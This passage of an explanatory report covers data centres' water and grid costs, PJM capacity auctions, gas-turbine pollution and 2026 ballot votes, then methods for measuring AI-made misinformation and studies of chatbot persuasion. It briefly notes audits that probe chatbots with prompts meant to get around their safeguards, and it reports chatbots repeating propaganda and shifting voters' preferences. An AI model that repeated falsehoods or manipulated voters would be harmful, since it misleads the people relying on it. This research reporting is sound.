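Han and colleagues estimate that American data centres will account for only 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of national public water withdrawals in 2030 if their water use per kWh stays at its 2024 level. But their growth from 2024 would require 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity, worth between $7 billion and $58 billion. In the optimistic case, if water use per kWh falls by 10 per cent a year, they would need 227 to 604 million gallons a day.

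The capacity figures are so large because a utility must be able to meet demand on the hottest day. Engineers describe this with a peaking factor, the highest daily use divided by the average. Suppose a data centre uses 0.2 million gallons on an average day and has a peaking factor of 6:

0.2 million × 6 = 1.2 million gallons a day

If the utility can spare 1 million gallons a day, the data centre's average use takes up a fifth of that. But the utility can't serve the site on the hottest day without expanding its pipes, pumps or treatment works. A factory with the same average use and a peaking factor of 1.5 would need 0.3 million gallons on its peak day.

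Saving water on cooler days doesn't solve this problem. If the operator switches to dry cooling on all but the hottest days, average use might fall to 0.05 million gallons while the peak stays at 1.2 million. Annual use and WUE would both fall by three quarters, but the utility would still need the same capacity.

Real peaking factors vary a lot. A data centre in West Des Moines, Iowa, used 4.3 times as much water in its busiest month as in an average month. Han and colleagues use a standard allowance to convert this to a daily factor of at least 6.45. The water request for a Wisconsin site was 0.7 million gallons a day, compared with an expected average of about 23,000, a factor of 30. Northern Virginia's data centres have a combined factor of only about 3.5 to 3.7, partly because they use different cooling systems.

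Han and colleagues used a factor of 4.5 throughout their national estimate. The estimate is proportional to this factor, so 3.5 would give about 540 to 1,130 million gallons. They call 4.5 conservative because operators tend to reserve more water than they expect to use. But the $58 billion figure assumes both the highest cost per gallon and the fastest growth. It is also the value of the capacity, which may be more than anyone would need to spend, since some utilities already have spare capacity.

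Their comparison with New York City also needs care because the data centre figures are for peak days, while the city's supply of about 1,000 million gallons a day is an average. On an average day, the additional data centres would use 155 to 323 million gallons, about a sixth to a third of the city's supply.

### Whether the river can

A utility needs enough water as well as large enough pipes. Akinade and colleagues cite a calculation that compares a withdrawal of 14 million litres (3.7 million gallons) a day with the usable flow of different rivers in a drought. The withdrawal would take 0.05 per cent of that flow on the Missouri and 104 per cent on the Salt River in Arizona. A city with reservoirs or imported water can supply more than its river alone would allow, but only while those supplies last.

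Judging a data centre's effect by the local water source can lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by the utility's capacity. Akinade and colleagues compared the water ten American data centres consume on a peak day with their utilities' capacity. The lowest share was 0.2 per cent in Henderson, Nevada, a desert city with a very large regional water system. The highest was 134 per cent in Lebanon, Indiana, where the utility is expanding and the share would be 25 per cent of the planned new supply. These shares count only the water consumed, so they understate the load on the utility, which must also deliver the water that sites return to the sewers.

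Akinade and colleagues project that peak water consumption at Google's site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, will exceed the utility's present capacity by 2029. However, they borrowed the peaking factor, the ratio of peak to average use, from the West Des Moines data centre. The peak would be only about a third as high with the factor of 2.21 measured in the area around Google's site in The Dalles, Oregon. Daily meter readings from Council Bluffs would show which estimate is closer.

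## Deciding who pays for the local costs of data centres

When a utility builds a power line or waterworks for a data centre, it recovers the cost through its customers' bills. Regulators decide how to split that cost between the data centre and its neighbours. The neighbours may also suffer harms that don't appear on any bill, such as exhaust from gas turbines.

### How one new customer changes everyone's bill

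Much of an electricity bill pays for things that cost the same however much power people use, such as wires and existing power stations. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year of these fixed costs and sells 10 TWh, so it charges 10 cents per kWh to cover them. A data centre then buys another 2 TWh at the same rate as everyone else. If the utility can serve it without building anything, it can spread the $1 billion over 12 TWh and cut the charge to 8.3 cents. If serving the data centre adds $200 million a year in fixed costs, the charge stays at 10 cents, and if it adds more than that, the charge rises for everyone.

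The IEA likewise expects steady new demand to lower prices on a grid with power to spare and raise them on a tight one. The effect depends on spare capacity at peak demand. A grid may have plenty of unused power on an April night and none on a hot July evening, and a data centre normally runs through both.

Utilities also have to build before they know how much electricity a data centre will use. Some developers never build, and others fill their buildings with servers gradually. The IEA notes that developers often ask for a larger connection than they need at first.

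If a utility spends $600 million on an upgrade and recovers it over 20 years from a million households, each household pays $30 a year before financing costs. If a contract recovers 85 per cent of the cost from the data centre, however much electricity it uses, each household pays $4.50 a year. Borrowing the money at 7 per cent would raise these figures to about $57 and $8.50.

The cost to households also depends on the length of the contract. If the data centre closes after 12 years and stops paying, households pay $4.50 a year until then and $30 a year for the remaining eight. That averages $14.70 a year before financing, more than three times what they would pay if the 85 per cent guarantee lasted all 20 years.

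### What the PJM auctions show

The best evidence on actual costs comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. PJM pays power stations to be available when demand peaks, and sets the payment in a capacity auction, normally held three years ahead. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, shows that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year. The three auctions since then have set prices between $325 and $334, and those prices would have been higher without a temporary cap.

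Data centres account for most of the recent growth in electricity demand. PJM (2025) raised its forecast of peak demand by about 5,250 MW between two successive auctions and attributed nearly 5,100 MW of the increase to data centres.

A small increase in demand can be very expensive because every power station in the auction receives the same price. Suppose a grid needs 100 MW and the price is $100 per megawatt, for a total of $10,000. A data centre adds 5 MW, and the next available power station charges $150 per megawatt. The price for all 105 MW rises to $150 per megawatt, for a total of $15,750. The data centre pays $750 of this, and the other customers pay $5,000 more than before for the same service. They would pay this extra $5,000 even if the data centre had paid for all the wires it needed.

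Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, estimates that data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total in the latest capacity auction, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total to data centres.

Dividing $6.3 billion equally among PJM's 67 million people gives about $94 each for the year. A typical resident will probably pay less than that, because businesses use much of the electricity and the data centres pay capacity charges themselves. The $16.4 billion is also not the final cost to customers because, as Power Magazine explains, some utilities own their power stations or have separate contracts, so the auction price doesn't apply to all the electricity they supply.

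Much of the cost comes from data centres that do not exist yet. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centres, and Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of this was for unbuilt sites that might open by the 2027/28 delivery year. If they don't open, customers will have paid for capacity they did not need. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast.

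### Fuel, old wires and auction rules

Higher capacity costs are only part of the reason electricity became more expensive. Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up from $43.5 billion in 2024. According to the monitor's breakdown, reported by Utility Dive, energy (the electricity itself) accounts for roughly $14 billion of the increase, capacity for $7 billion to $8 billion, and transmission for less than $1 billion.

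The energy component depends heavily on the price of natural gas, which was unusually low in 2024 and rose sharply in 2025. Data centres also raise the energy component, because grid operators run more expensive power stations to meet the extra demand. The breakdown doesn't separate these two causes, so it would be wrong to blame data centres for the whole 54 per cent rise, or to limit their effect to the third or so that came from capacity. The capacity component also understates what customers pay now, because the ninefold price increase took effect only in June 2025.

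Wholesale figures leave out the cost of local wires. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that replacing and strengthening old local grids had been a major cause of rising American electricity prices. They also found that between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, as the fixed-cost arithmetic would predict for grids with spare capacity. This is compatible with the results of PJM's recent auctions, which reflect what happens once spare capacity runs out.

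Average bills in New Jersey rose by 17 to 20 per cent in 2025, and Lahvis and colleagues attribute this partly to capacity prices. They also blame slow permits and equipment shortages, which keep developers from building power stations even when prices are high. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes a shortage of about 6,500 MW to both data centre demand and supply-chain problems.

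Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put most of the blame on PJM itself. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in it cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They were writing for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own energy model and so has a commercial interest in finding faults in PJM's. Even if the estimate is right, data centres are still partly responsible. Bad auction rules can make each new megawatt of demand more expensive than it needs to be, but most of that new demand comes from data centres.

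### Gas turbines next door

A developer can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating electricity on site. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power to serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Without a grid connection for backup, a developer needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. On-site power spares other customers some of the cost of new lines and power stations, but the generators release exhaust near people's homes.

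The best-known case is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in 2024. xAI ran gas turbines at the site without air permits, and local officials treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without one. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the site, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs and estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 US tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases irritate the lungs and help to form smog.

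In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines, with a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Per turbine, that is between a sixth and a tenth of the earlier estimate, mainly because the permit requires pollution controls. Existing equipment could therefore have prevented most of the harm, but the temporary exemption removed the legal pressure to install it.

The company used a similar approach to power a second data centre a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators approved 41 permanent turbines there in March 2026. The following month the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in federal court, alleging that the company had been running 27 turbines without permits.

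Researchers price such pollution by estimating how far it spreads, how many people breathe it, and how many extra illnesses and deaths it causes, then assigning a dollar value to each illness and death. *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), a study from the California Institute of Technology and the University of California, Riverside, put the health cost of American data centres at up to about $20 billion a year by 2030. Most of this comes from deaths, so the total depends heavily on the value the researchers assign to a life. The total also includes pollution from distant power stations and backup generators. It can't show the cost of one site's turbines, which depends on the wind, the pollution controls and how many people live nearby.

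### The developers' case

Data centres can bring a lot of money to a small place. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) lists economic growth, jobs and a larger tax base as the benefits supporters claim. The tax argument is probably the strongest, because a data centre contains expensive equipment but needs few staff once built. The city manager of Coweta, Oklahoma, expects the school district to gain the most from planned data centres there, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026). A mayor quoted in the same article worries more about what would happen to the roads and the high school without development.

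The tax breaks that attract developers reduce this benefit. Michigan Public puts the cost of Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres at about $1.9 billion, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projection of nearly $3.3 billion for the exemption in Texas. These figures overstate the loss if some of the data centres would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. But the town collects the property tax while the state gives up the sales tax, so a project can benefit a school district while costing the state's taxpayers more than they gain.

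Developers can also help the grid. A large, steady customer can share the cost of power lines that a utility needed to replace anyway. The IEA expects data centres to install 20 to 25 GW of batteries worldwide by 2030. These could support the grid when demand is high if operators had an incentive to offer them.

In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep that pledge under PJM's current rules. A company that pays its own bill in full can still raise the auction price for everyone else.

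### Making the data centre pay

**Special tariffs** address the cost of grid upgrades built for demand that never comes. Ohio's regulator approved one for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio then reported that connection requests had fallen from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many developers had requested power they were not sure they would need.

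Such a contract works only if the company that signs it can pay. If a developer sets up a separate company for each site and one of those companies fails, the utility may recover little unless it holds a deposit or a guarantee. PJM's staff have suggested requiring large customers to post financial security for the capacity they plan to buy, according to Utility Dive. A tariff for wires also does not prevent data centres from raising the capacity price.

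**A separate capacity auction** would address that problem. Under the monitor's proposal, data centres would build or contract for their own power stations, or buy new capacity under 15-year contracts in an auction of their own. Other customers would no longer pay a price set by data centre demand. However, both groups would still compete for the same turbines, transformers and construction crews, so other customers could still bear some of the cost.

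PJM chose a different plan, a one-off "backstop" auction to fill the shortage. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM submitted it to the federal energy regulator in August and said the plan's success depended on states protecting their own customers from having costs shifted onto them. The plan therefore leaves state regulators to decide who pays. New Jersey has passed a law that will begin allocating more of these costs and risks to data centres.

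**Flexible connections** reduce the new capacity a grid needs. Suppose a 100 MW data centre agrees to cut its draw by 40 MW during the 50 hours of the year when supply is tightest. Grid planners then need to provide it with only 60 MW in those hours, and the data centre gives up about 0.2 per cent of its annual electricity. In return, it may be connected years earlier. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off new users above 75 MW in an emergency. The board of PJM, another grid operator, proposed its own curtailment plan in July 2026 (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*).

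The weakness is that many data centres would respond by starting diesel or gas generators, often on hot days when the air is already bad. A flexible connection should therefore come with limits on backup generators and penalties large enough to make an operator interrupt profitable work.

**Clean-power requirements** address emissions more than bills. As with the nuclear contracts described earlier, a company can meet a yearly target by buying power from a plant that was already running. A rule that requires new generation, matched to the company's electricity use hour by hour, is harder to meet through accounting alone, and it helps the grid more if the new generation covers peak demand.

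**Payments for water works** should depend on the peak supply a data centre reserves, not on its annual use. However, no payment can make up for a lack of water in the river.

### Reporting duties

Regulators can't set a fair tariff without knowing how much energy and water data centres use. The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, waste heat and renewable energy each year. The public sees only combined figures, so residents can't look up the figures for their local data centre.

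The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record or estimate how much energy a model consumed and to give regulators the figure on request. Most open-source models are exempt. The requirement covers a model's development, so regulators learn little from it about the electricity used to answer users' requests, and nothing about which town supplied it.

American rules vary by state. The 2025 Texas law makes large users disclose whether they have requested power for the same project elsewhere in the state, which addresses the problem of promised demand. In 2025, California's Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made data centres report their water use. Reporting costs little compared with a new substation, but it lowers bills only if a regulator uses the figures.

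### Moratoria and the vote of November 2026

A moratorium stops new projects for a fixed period, which can give a town time to write rules on noise, water or tariffs if it has none. It doesn't affect data centres that are already running, and developers may build in the next county. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Turner Lee and West, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, argues for holding companies accountable instead. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* adds that pauses could disrupt the growth that technology companies and their investors expect. That disruption may matter to a national government, but it's a weak reason for one town to accept higher bills.

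Voters have been less cautious, siding with limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Bonatesta (2026) counted the results in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
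| Zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Advisory vote against data centres | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory vote in favour of data centres | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning or other step towards a project | 6 | Defeated |
| Extra review of projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Defeated |

Harwood was the exception. Nine of the other 40 measures were advisory. Bans were more common than rules about payment, but one measure in Perry, Ohio, requires developers seeking certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees.

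The places that voted were not a random sample, because measures tend to reach the ballot where people already object to a project. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ohio alone held 21 of the votes. But it also cites a national exit poll in which 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Neither the ballots nor the poll shows how many opponents would change their minds if the developer paid the full cost.

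Turner Lee and West (2026), in *How the 2026 midterms could reshape data center policy*, thought the results might bring "more policy shifts around data center development and the broader tech sector itself". Some politicians had acted before the election. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's governor, who had courted data centres for years, imposed new restrictions in August, and that the governor of Texas proposed keeping data centres out of rural communities and ending their tax incentives. The Texas governor still lost to an opponent who had campaigned for a moratorium. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity.

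A local vote does not always lead to a state law, however. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) quotes a J.P. Morgan strategist who said that earlier efforts to slow construction had been temporary or had struggled to advance. According to MultiState, which tracks state legislation, Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it. Three Maine communities then approved six-month moratoria in November.

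## Finding out how much AI-made falsehood people meet

A voter might watch a recording of a candidate that someone faked to deceive people. They might open a web page that someone generated to earn advertising money, which pays the same whether the page is true or false. They might also ask a chatbot for the date of an election and get the wrong one, though nobody intended the mistake. Researchers study each of these in a different way, and most of their methods don't measure what people saw.

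### Lists of known fakes

The magazine *WIRED* collected 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

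That number is surprisingly small, but such a list misses every fake that nobody reported. The German Marshall Fund, a policy organisation, listed 133 deepfakes related to the same year's elections, though it started collecting in September 2023. *WIRED* also included a video that used a hired actor and no AI. *WIRED*'s list is therefore better evidence of how people used AI than of how often they used it.

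In fact-checkers' counts from 2024, cited by Kapoor and Narayanan, "cheap fakes" such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video outnumbered AI-made content by seven to one in the US election and by more than 20 to one in Bangladesh. These ratios have probably shifted since then. At the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa, AI-made fakes rose by 308 per cent between 2024 and 2025 and reached a quarter of all its checks, according to Pesquisa FAPESP (2026).

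Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) presented the same figure as growth in the "dissemination" of fakes, which can't be measured from Lupa's files. Fact-checkers choose what to check, and they may have looked harder for AI once it became a news story. Each entry also counts once, no matter how many people saw the item.

Counts of AI-made political content before Brazil's October 2026 election vary widely depending on what they include. Lupa and the university FAAP found at least 40 AI-made political videos and images that went viral between February and June, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election*. A wider count, in Jornal de Brasília's *Levantamento aponta uso indevido de IA em conteúdos políticos* (2026), reached 413. Lupa's VigIA project then recorded 554 deepfakes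 in about six weeks, according to Bezerra's *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | What researchers counted | Total | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | AI-made political items that went viral | at least 40 | 0.3 |
| 1 January to 16 August | AI-made political items | 413 | 1.8 |
| 16 August to 28 September | Deepfakes about the first round of voting | 554 | 13 |

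The daily rate appears to rise more than fortyfold. Some of the increase may be real, because people post more about politics as a vote approaches, but the first count included only viral items and the last was not limited to them. VigIA's total also leaves out some of the 920 AI-made items it analysed, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026).

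Researchers can avoid some of this by choosing accounts in advance and examining what they post. *Desinformação nas Presidenciais 2026* did this with the candidates in Portugal's presidential election. Its percentages imply only 26 cases of disinformation, so a single case shifts a share by almost four percentage points. The method also leaves out anonymous accounts, whose owners have less to lose if someone exposes a fake.

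Paid adverts are easier to trace, because Meta and Google publish libraries of political adverts with rough figures for how often each one appeared. Someone still has to decide which adverts count as deceptive. In October 2025, early in the US midterm campaign for 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a video advert in which an AI-made Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said "Every day gets better for us" about a government shutdown. Schumer had said those words to a reporter, but the footage was fabricated, so the advert would belong in a count of fake footage but not in a count of fake statements. The libraries also leave out the free copies that supporters and news programmes pass on.

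### How far to trust a detector

Software that recognises AI-made content could in principle scan a random sample of posts, including those nobody complained about. Its mistakes matter most when AI-made content is rare. Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 posts are AI-made, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

- AI-made posts flagged: 200 × 0.90 = 180
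- other posts flagged: 9,800 × 0.05 = 490
- share of flags that are right: 180 / 670 = 27 per cent

A researcher who reported the raw flags would put AI's share at 6.7 per cent, more than three times the truth. A standard correction removes the expected false alarms:

share = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2 per cent. But the researcher has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the researcher assumes 5 per cent and the rate on these posts is really 6 per cent, a true figure of 2 per cent will be estimated as 3.2 per cent. If the rate is really 4 per cent, it will be estimated as 0.8 per cent.

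Detectors may not work as well on real posts as they do in the laboratory, because people compress and crop images and videos, and make them with tools the detectors' developers never tested. In the Lupa and FAAP study, detection tools often failed to identify the viral fakes.

The same detector would be much more useful to a fact-checker who receives 10,000 suspicious clips, half of them AI-made. It would flag 4,500 correctly and 250 wrongly, so about 95 per cent of its flags would be right. Even a correct flag shows only that AI made the clip, not that it is false.

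### Asking voters what they saw

The polling company Opinium, working with the think tank Demos, surveyed 2,005 UK adults online between 30 April and 6 May 2026, just before local and devolved elections (Opinium, *AI, elections and online misinformation*). Thirty per cent said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a candidate or politician (Lepper, 2026, *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates*).

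Unlike a list of fakes, this figure estimates how many people encountered something, and its sampling error is only about two points. The larger problem is that respondents had to recognise AI themselves, and Demos told *The Independent* that many voters were unsure how to tell what was true (Cooke, 2026). The estimate therefore leaves out people who were taken in by a good fake and includes people who mistook a real clip for one. The question also covered satire and openly AI-made campaign material, so Demos's conclusion that deepfakes are "already flooding" people's feeds goes further than the 30 per cent figure supports.

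### Pages written for advertising income

A website owner who publishes for advertising income needs each page to earn more than it costs. As an illustration, if adverts bring in $5 per thousand views and a writer charges $20 for an article, the article needs 4,000 views to break even. If a model writes it for two cents, it needs four. Cheap writing makes it profitable to publish pages that hardly anyone opens, so the number of pages can multiply without a matching rise in readers.

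Counting pages or sites is therefore a poor measure of exposure. Researchers need data on visits, preferably excluding bots. They then need to check a sample of the most-read pages for false claims, since much of this material is dull but not false.

Detectors work better on whole sites than on single posts because a site has many pages. With the error rates above, a detector would flag two or three pages out of 50 on a site written entirely by people, and about 45 on one written entirely by AI. Sites that mix human and AI writing are harder to classify, and so are sites whose human writers have a style the detector tends to flag.

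### False answers to honest questions

An audit puts a fixed list of questions to chatbots and checks the answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, ran a particularly large one with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from four free chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. It published two of the results below in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

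| Audit | Date of test | Questions | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | 30 that audiences had asked about the news | Significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | False claims in the news | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | over 28% |
| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | 30 about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran | Anything short of a clear debunking | about 25% |

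These rates don't form a trend, because the audits used different questions and definitions of failure. The EBU's headline figure was 45 per cent, but that includes every kind of significant problem, such as missing sources or opinions presented as fact. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, largely because of Google's Gemini. The auditors also asked the chatbots to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users would do.

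The share of answers with significant problems varied widely across the questions on the EBU's list. Excluding sourcing problems, it was 9 per cent for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48 per cent for one about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A list with nine questions like the first for every one like the second would produce a rate of about 13 per cent, while the reverse proportions would produce 44 per cent with the same chatbots. To estimate what users encounter, auditors would have to weight the questions by how often people ask them, and only the companies have those records.

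NewsGuard tests chatbots on claims it already knows to be false, so its rate doesn't measure how often their news answers are wrong overall. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that NewsGuard asks about each claim neutrally, then as if the claim were true, and then as someone trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Only the first two kinds of prompt resemble honest questions.

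The rise in false responses that NewsGuard reported, from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent a year later, partly reflects chatbots answering more questions. Over the same year, refusals fell from 31 per cent to zero as chatbots gained web search, according to The Decoder. Among the questions that chatbots did answer, the false share rose from 26 to 35 per cent. Correct debunkings rose from 51 to 65 per cent of all responses. NewsGuard ran the audit again in May 2026, but gives the results only in a report that readers have to request. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing its 2025 study in July 2026.

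A test run on a single day can make a product look worse than it usually is. Demos tested five AI services on one day before the 2026 Scottish election, and Local Government Lawyer reports that the errors included a wrong election date and an invented candidate. *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* reports that ChatGPT made factual errors in 46 per cent of its answers and Grok in 9 per cent. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No chatbot repeated the main false claims about sensitive civic topics, but several gave outdated facts or applied one UK nation's rules to all four.

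AI answers can include claims that their linked sources don't support. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries, though only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated.

NPR's test is especially useful because NPR also put the same questions to ordinary search engines as a baseline. It recorded a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots left the false story unchallenged less often than the search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google objected that such questions are "rare". That is a good reason not to apply the failure rate to all searches, but it doesn't undermine the comparison, because every product was tested on the same questions.

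### Why more fakes need not mean more exposure

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute. They estimate that someone could have made each of the deceptive items from 2024 without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, so production costs had not been holding propagandists back. Demand also limits reach, because people look for material that fits what they already believe, and additional falsehoods compete for the attention of the same partisans.

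Suppose someone scrolls past 300 posts a day, of which three are false. Propagandists then start using AI and publish nine new false posts for every one written by hand. If the platform's ranking and the person's tastes stay the same, that person may still see three false posts a day, but on average 2.7 of them are now AI-made. Fact-checkers would record a large rise in AI content even though the person saw no more falsehood than before.

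Kapoor and Narayanan think their demand argument fits best where politics is polarised, elections are close and both sides can already reach their voters. They find it less convincing where one side gains a new way to reach people.

### Where cheap production can widen exposure

**Recommendation feeds** can show a video to people who don't follow its maker, so a propagandist can publish many versions and see which ones spread. If one video in 1,000 catches on, 50 videos have about a 5 per cent chance of producing a hit, while 5,000 are almost certain to produce at least one and would produce five on average. Without AI, 5,000 videos at $200 each would cost $1 million. In Brazil, videos of AI-made "voters" announcing their choice for president drew 7.4 million views on TikTok, according to *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (Bortolon, 2026). That is a sizeable audience, though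 some people will have watched several times and Brazil has more than 150 million voters.

**Breaking news** lets falsehoods spread before accurate reporting is available. NewsGuard recorded a 40 per cent failure rate in June 2025, counting refusals as failures, and attributed it to reliable information being scarce or late during fast-moving events. The EBU's auditors also found many problems with developing stories, such as the Myanmar earthquake's death toll.

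**Languages with little reliable reporting** pose a similar problem, and AI lets a propagandist write in them without hiring anyone who speaks them. Georgia's public broadcaster told the EBU that most chatbot answers relied on English-language summaries even when it asked for its own reporting. But the size of a language is only part of the explanation, because chatbots also failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*), and both languages have enormous amounts of text online. State control of the media in Russia and China probably matters more for those two languages.

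**Chatbots and AI summaries** can carry a propagandist's claims to people who would never visit the original site. Reporters Without Borders found chatbots serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). In NPR's test, however, AI answers mostly cited state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, so AI may partly be replacing search as a route to these claims. Summaries deserve more attention than chatbots for now because they did worse in that test and reach more people. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of Americans read AI summaries of search results, while about 10 per cent get news from chatbots.

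## Testing whether AI-made content changes beliefs and votes

A fake video can change an election only if voters see it, some of them believe it, the belief affects how they vote, and enough of them vote differently to change the result. Surveys and audits measure the first step, exposure. Most experiments measure the second, belief, by showing people a message or having them talk to a chatbot, then comparing their opinions with those of a control group. A few experiments also record what people do next, such as signing a petition. Field experiments test several steps at once, because people come across the content in something like their normal lives. The election result is the final step, but it also reflects everything else that happened in the campaign.

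A rough estimate multiplies the steps:

change in support = share of voters reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts until polling day

Suppose 5 per cent of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot, the conversation raises their support for its candidate by 10 percentage points, and a third of that effect lasts. Support among all voters then rises by 0.17 points (0.05 × 10 × 1/3). In a two-candidate race the margin changes by 0.33 points, because each vote gained is one the opponent loses. An effect that looks very large in an experiment would therefore decide only a very close election.

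### Conversations with persuasive chatbots

Hause Lin and colleagues ran the best-known election experiments, which *Nature* published in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of them, and then rated it again. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

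Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on this scale still prefers the same candidate, so a 10-point shift does not mean that 10 per cent of voters changed sides. But David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland did switch when asked how they would vote that day (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). He told Scientific American that the shift in the US was "not a huge effect", though larger than that of campaign adverts.

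A second large study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science*. British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Telling models to use facts and evidence in their arguments raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

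*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. The models beat every group, including elite debaters paid to prepare, largely because they wrote more and replied faster. They averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

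The table compares the shifts on 100-point scales.

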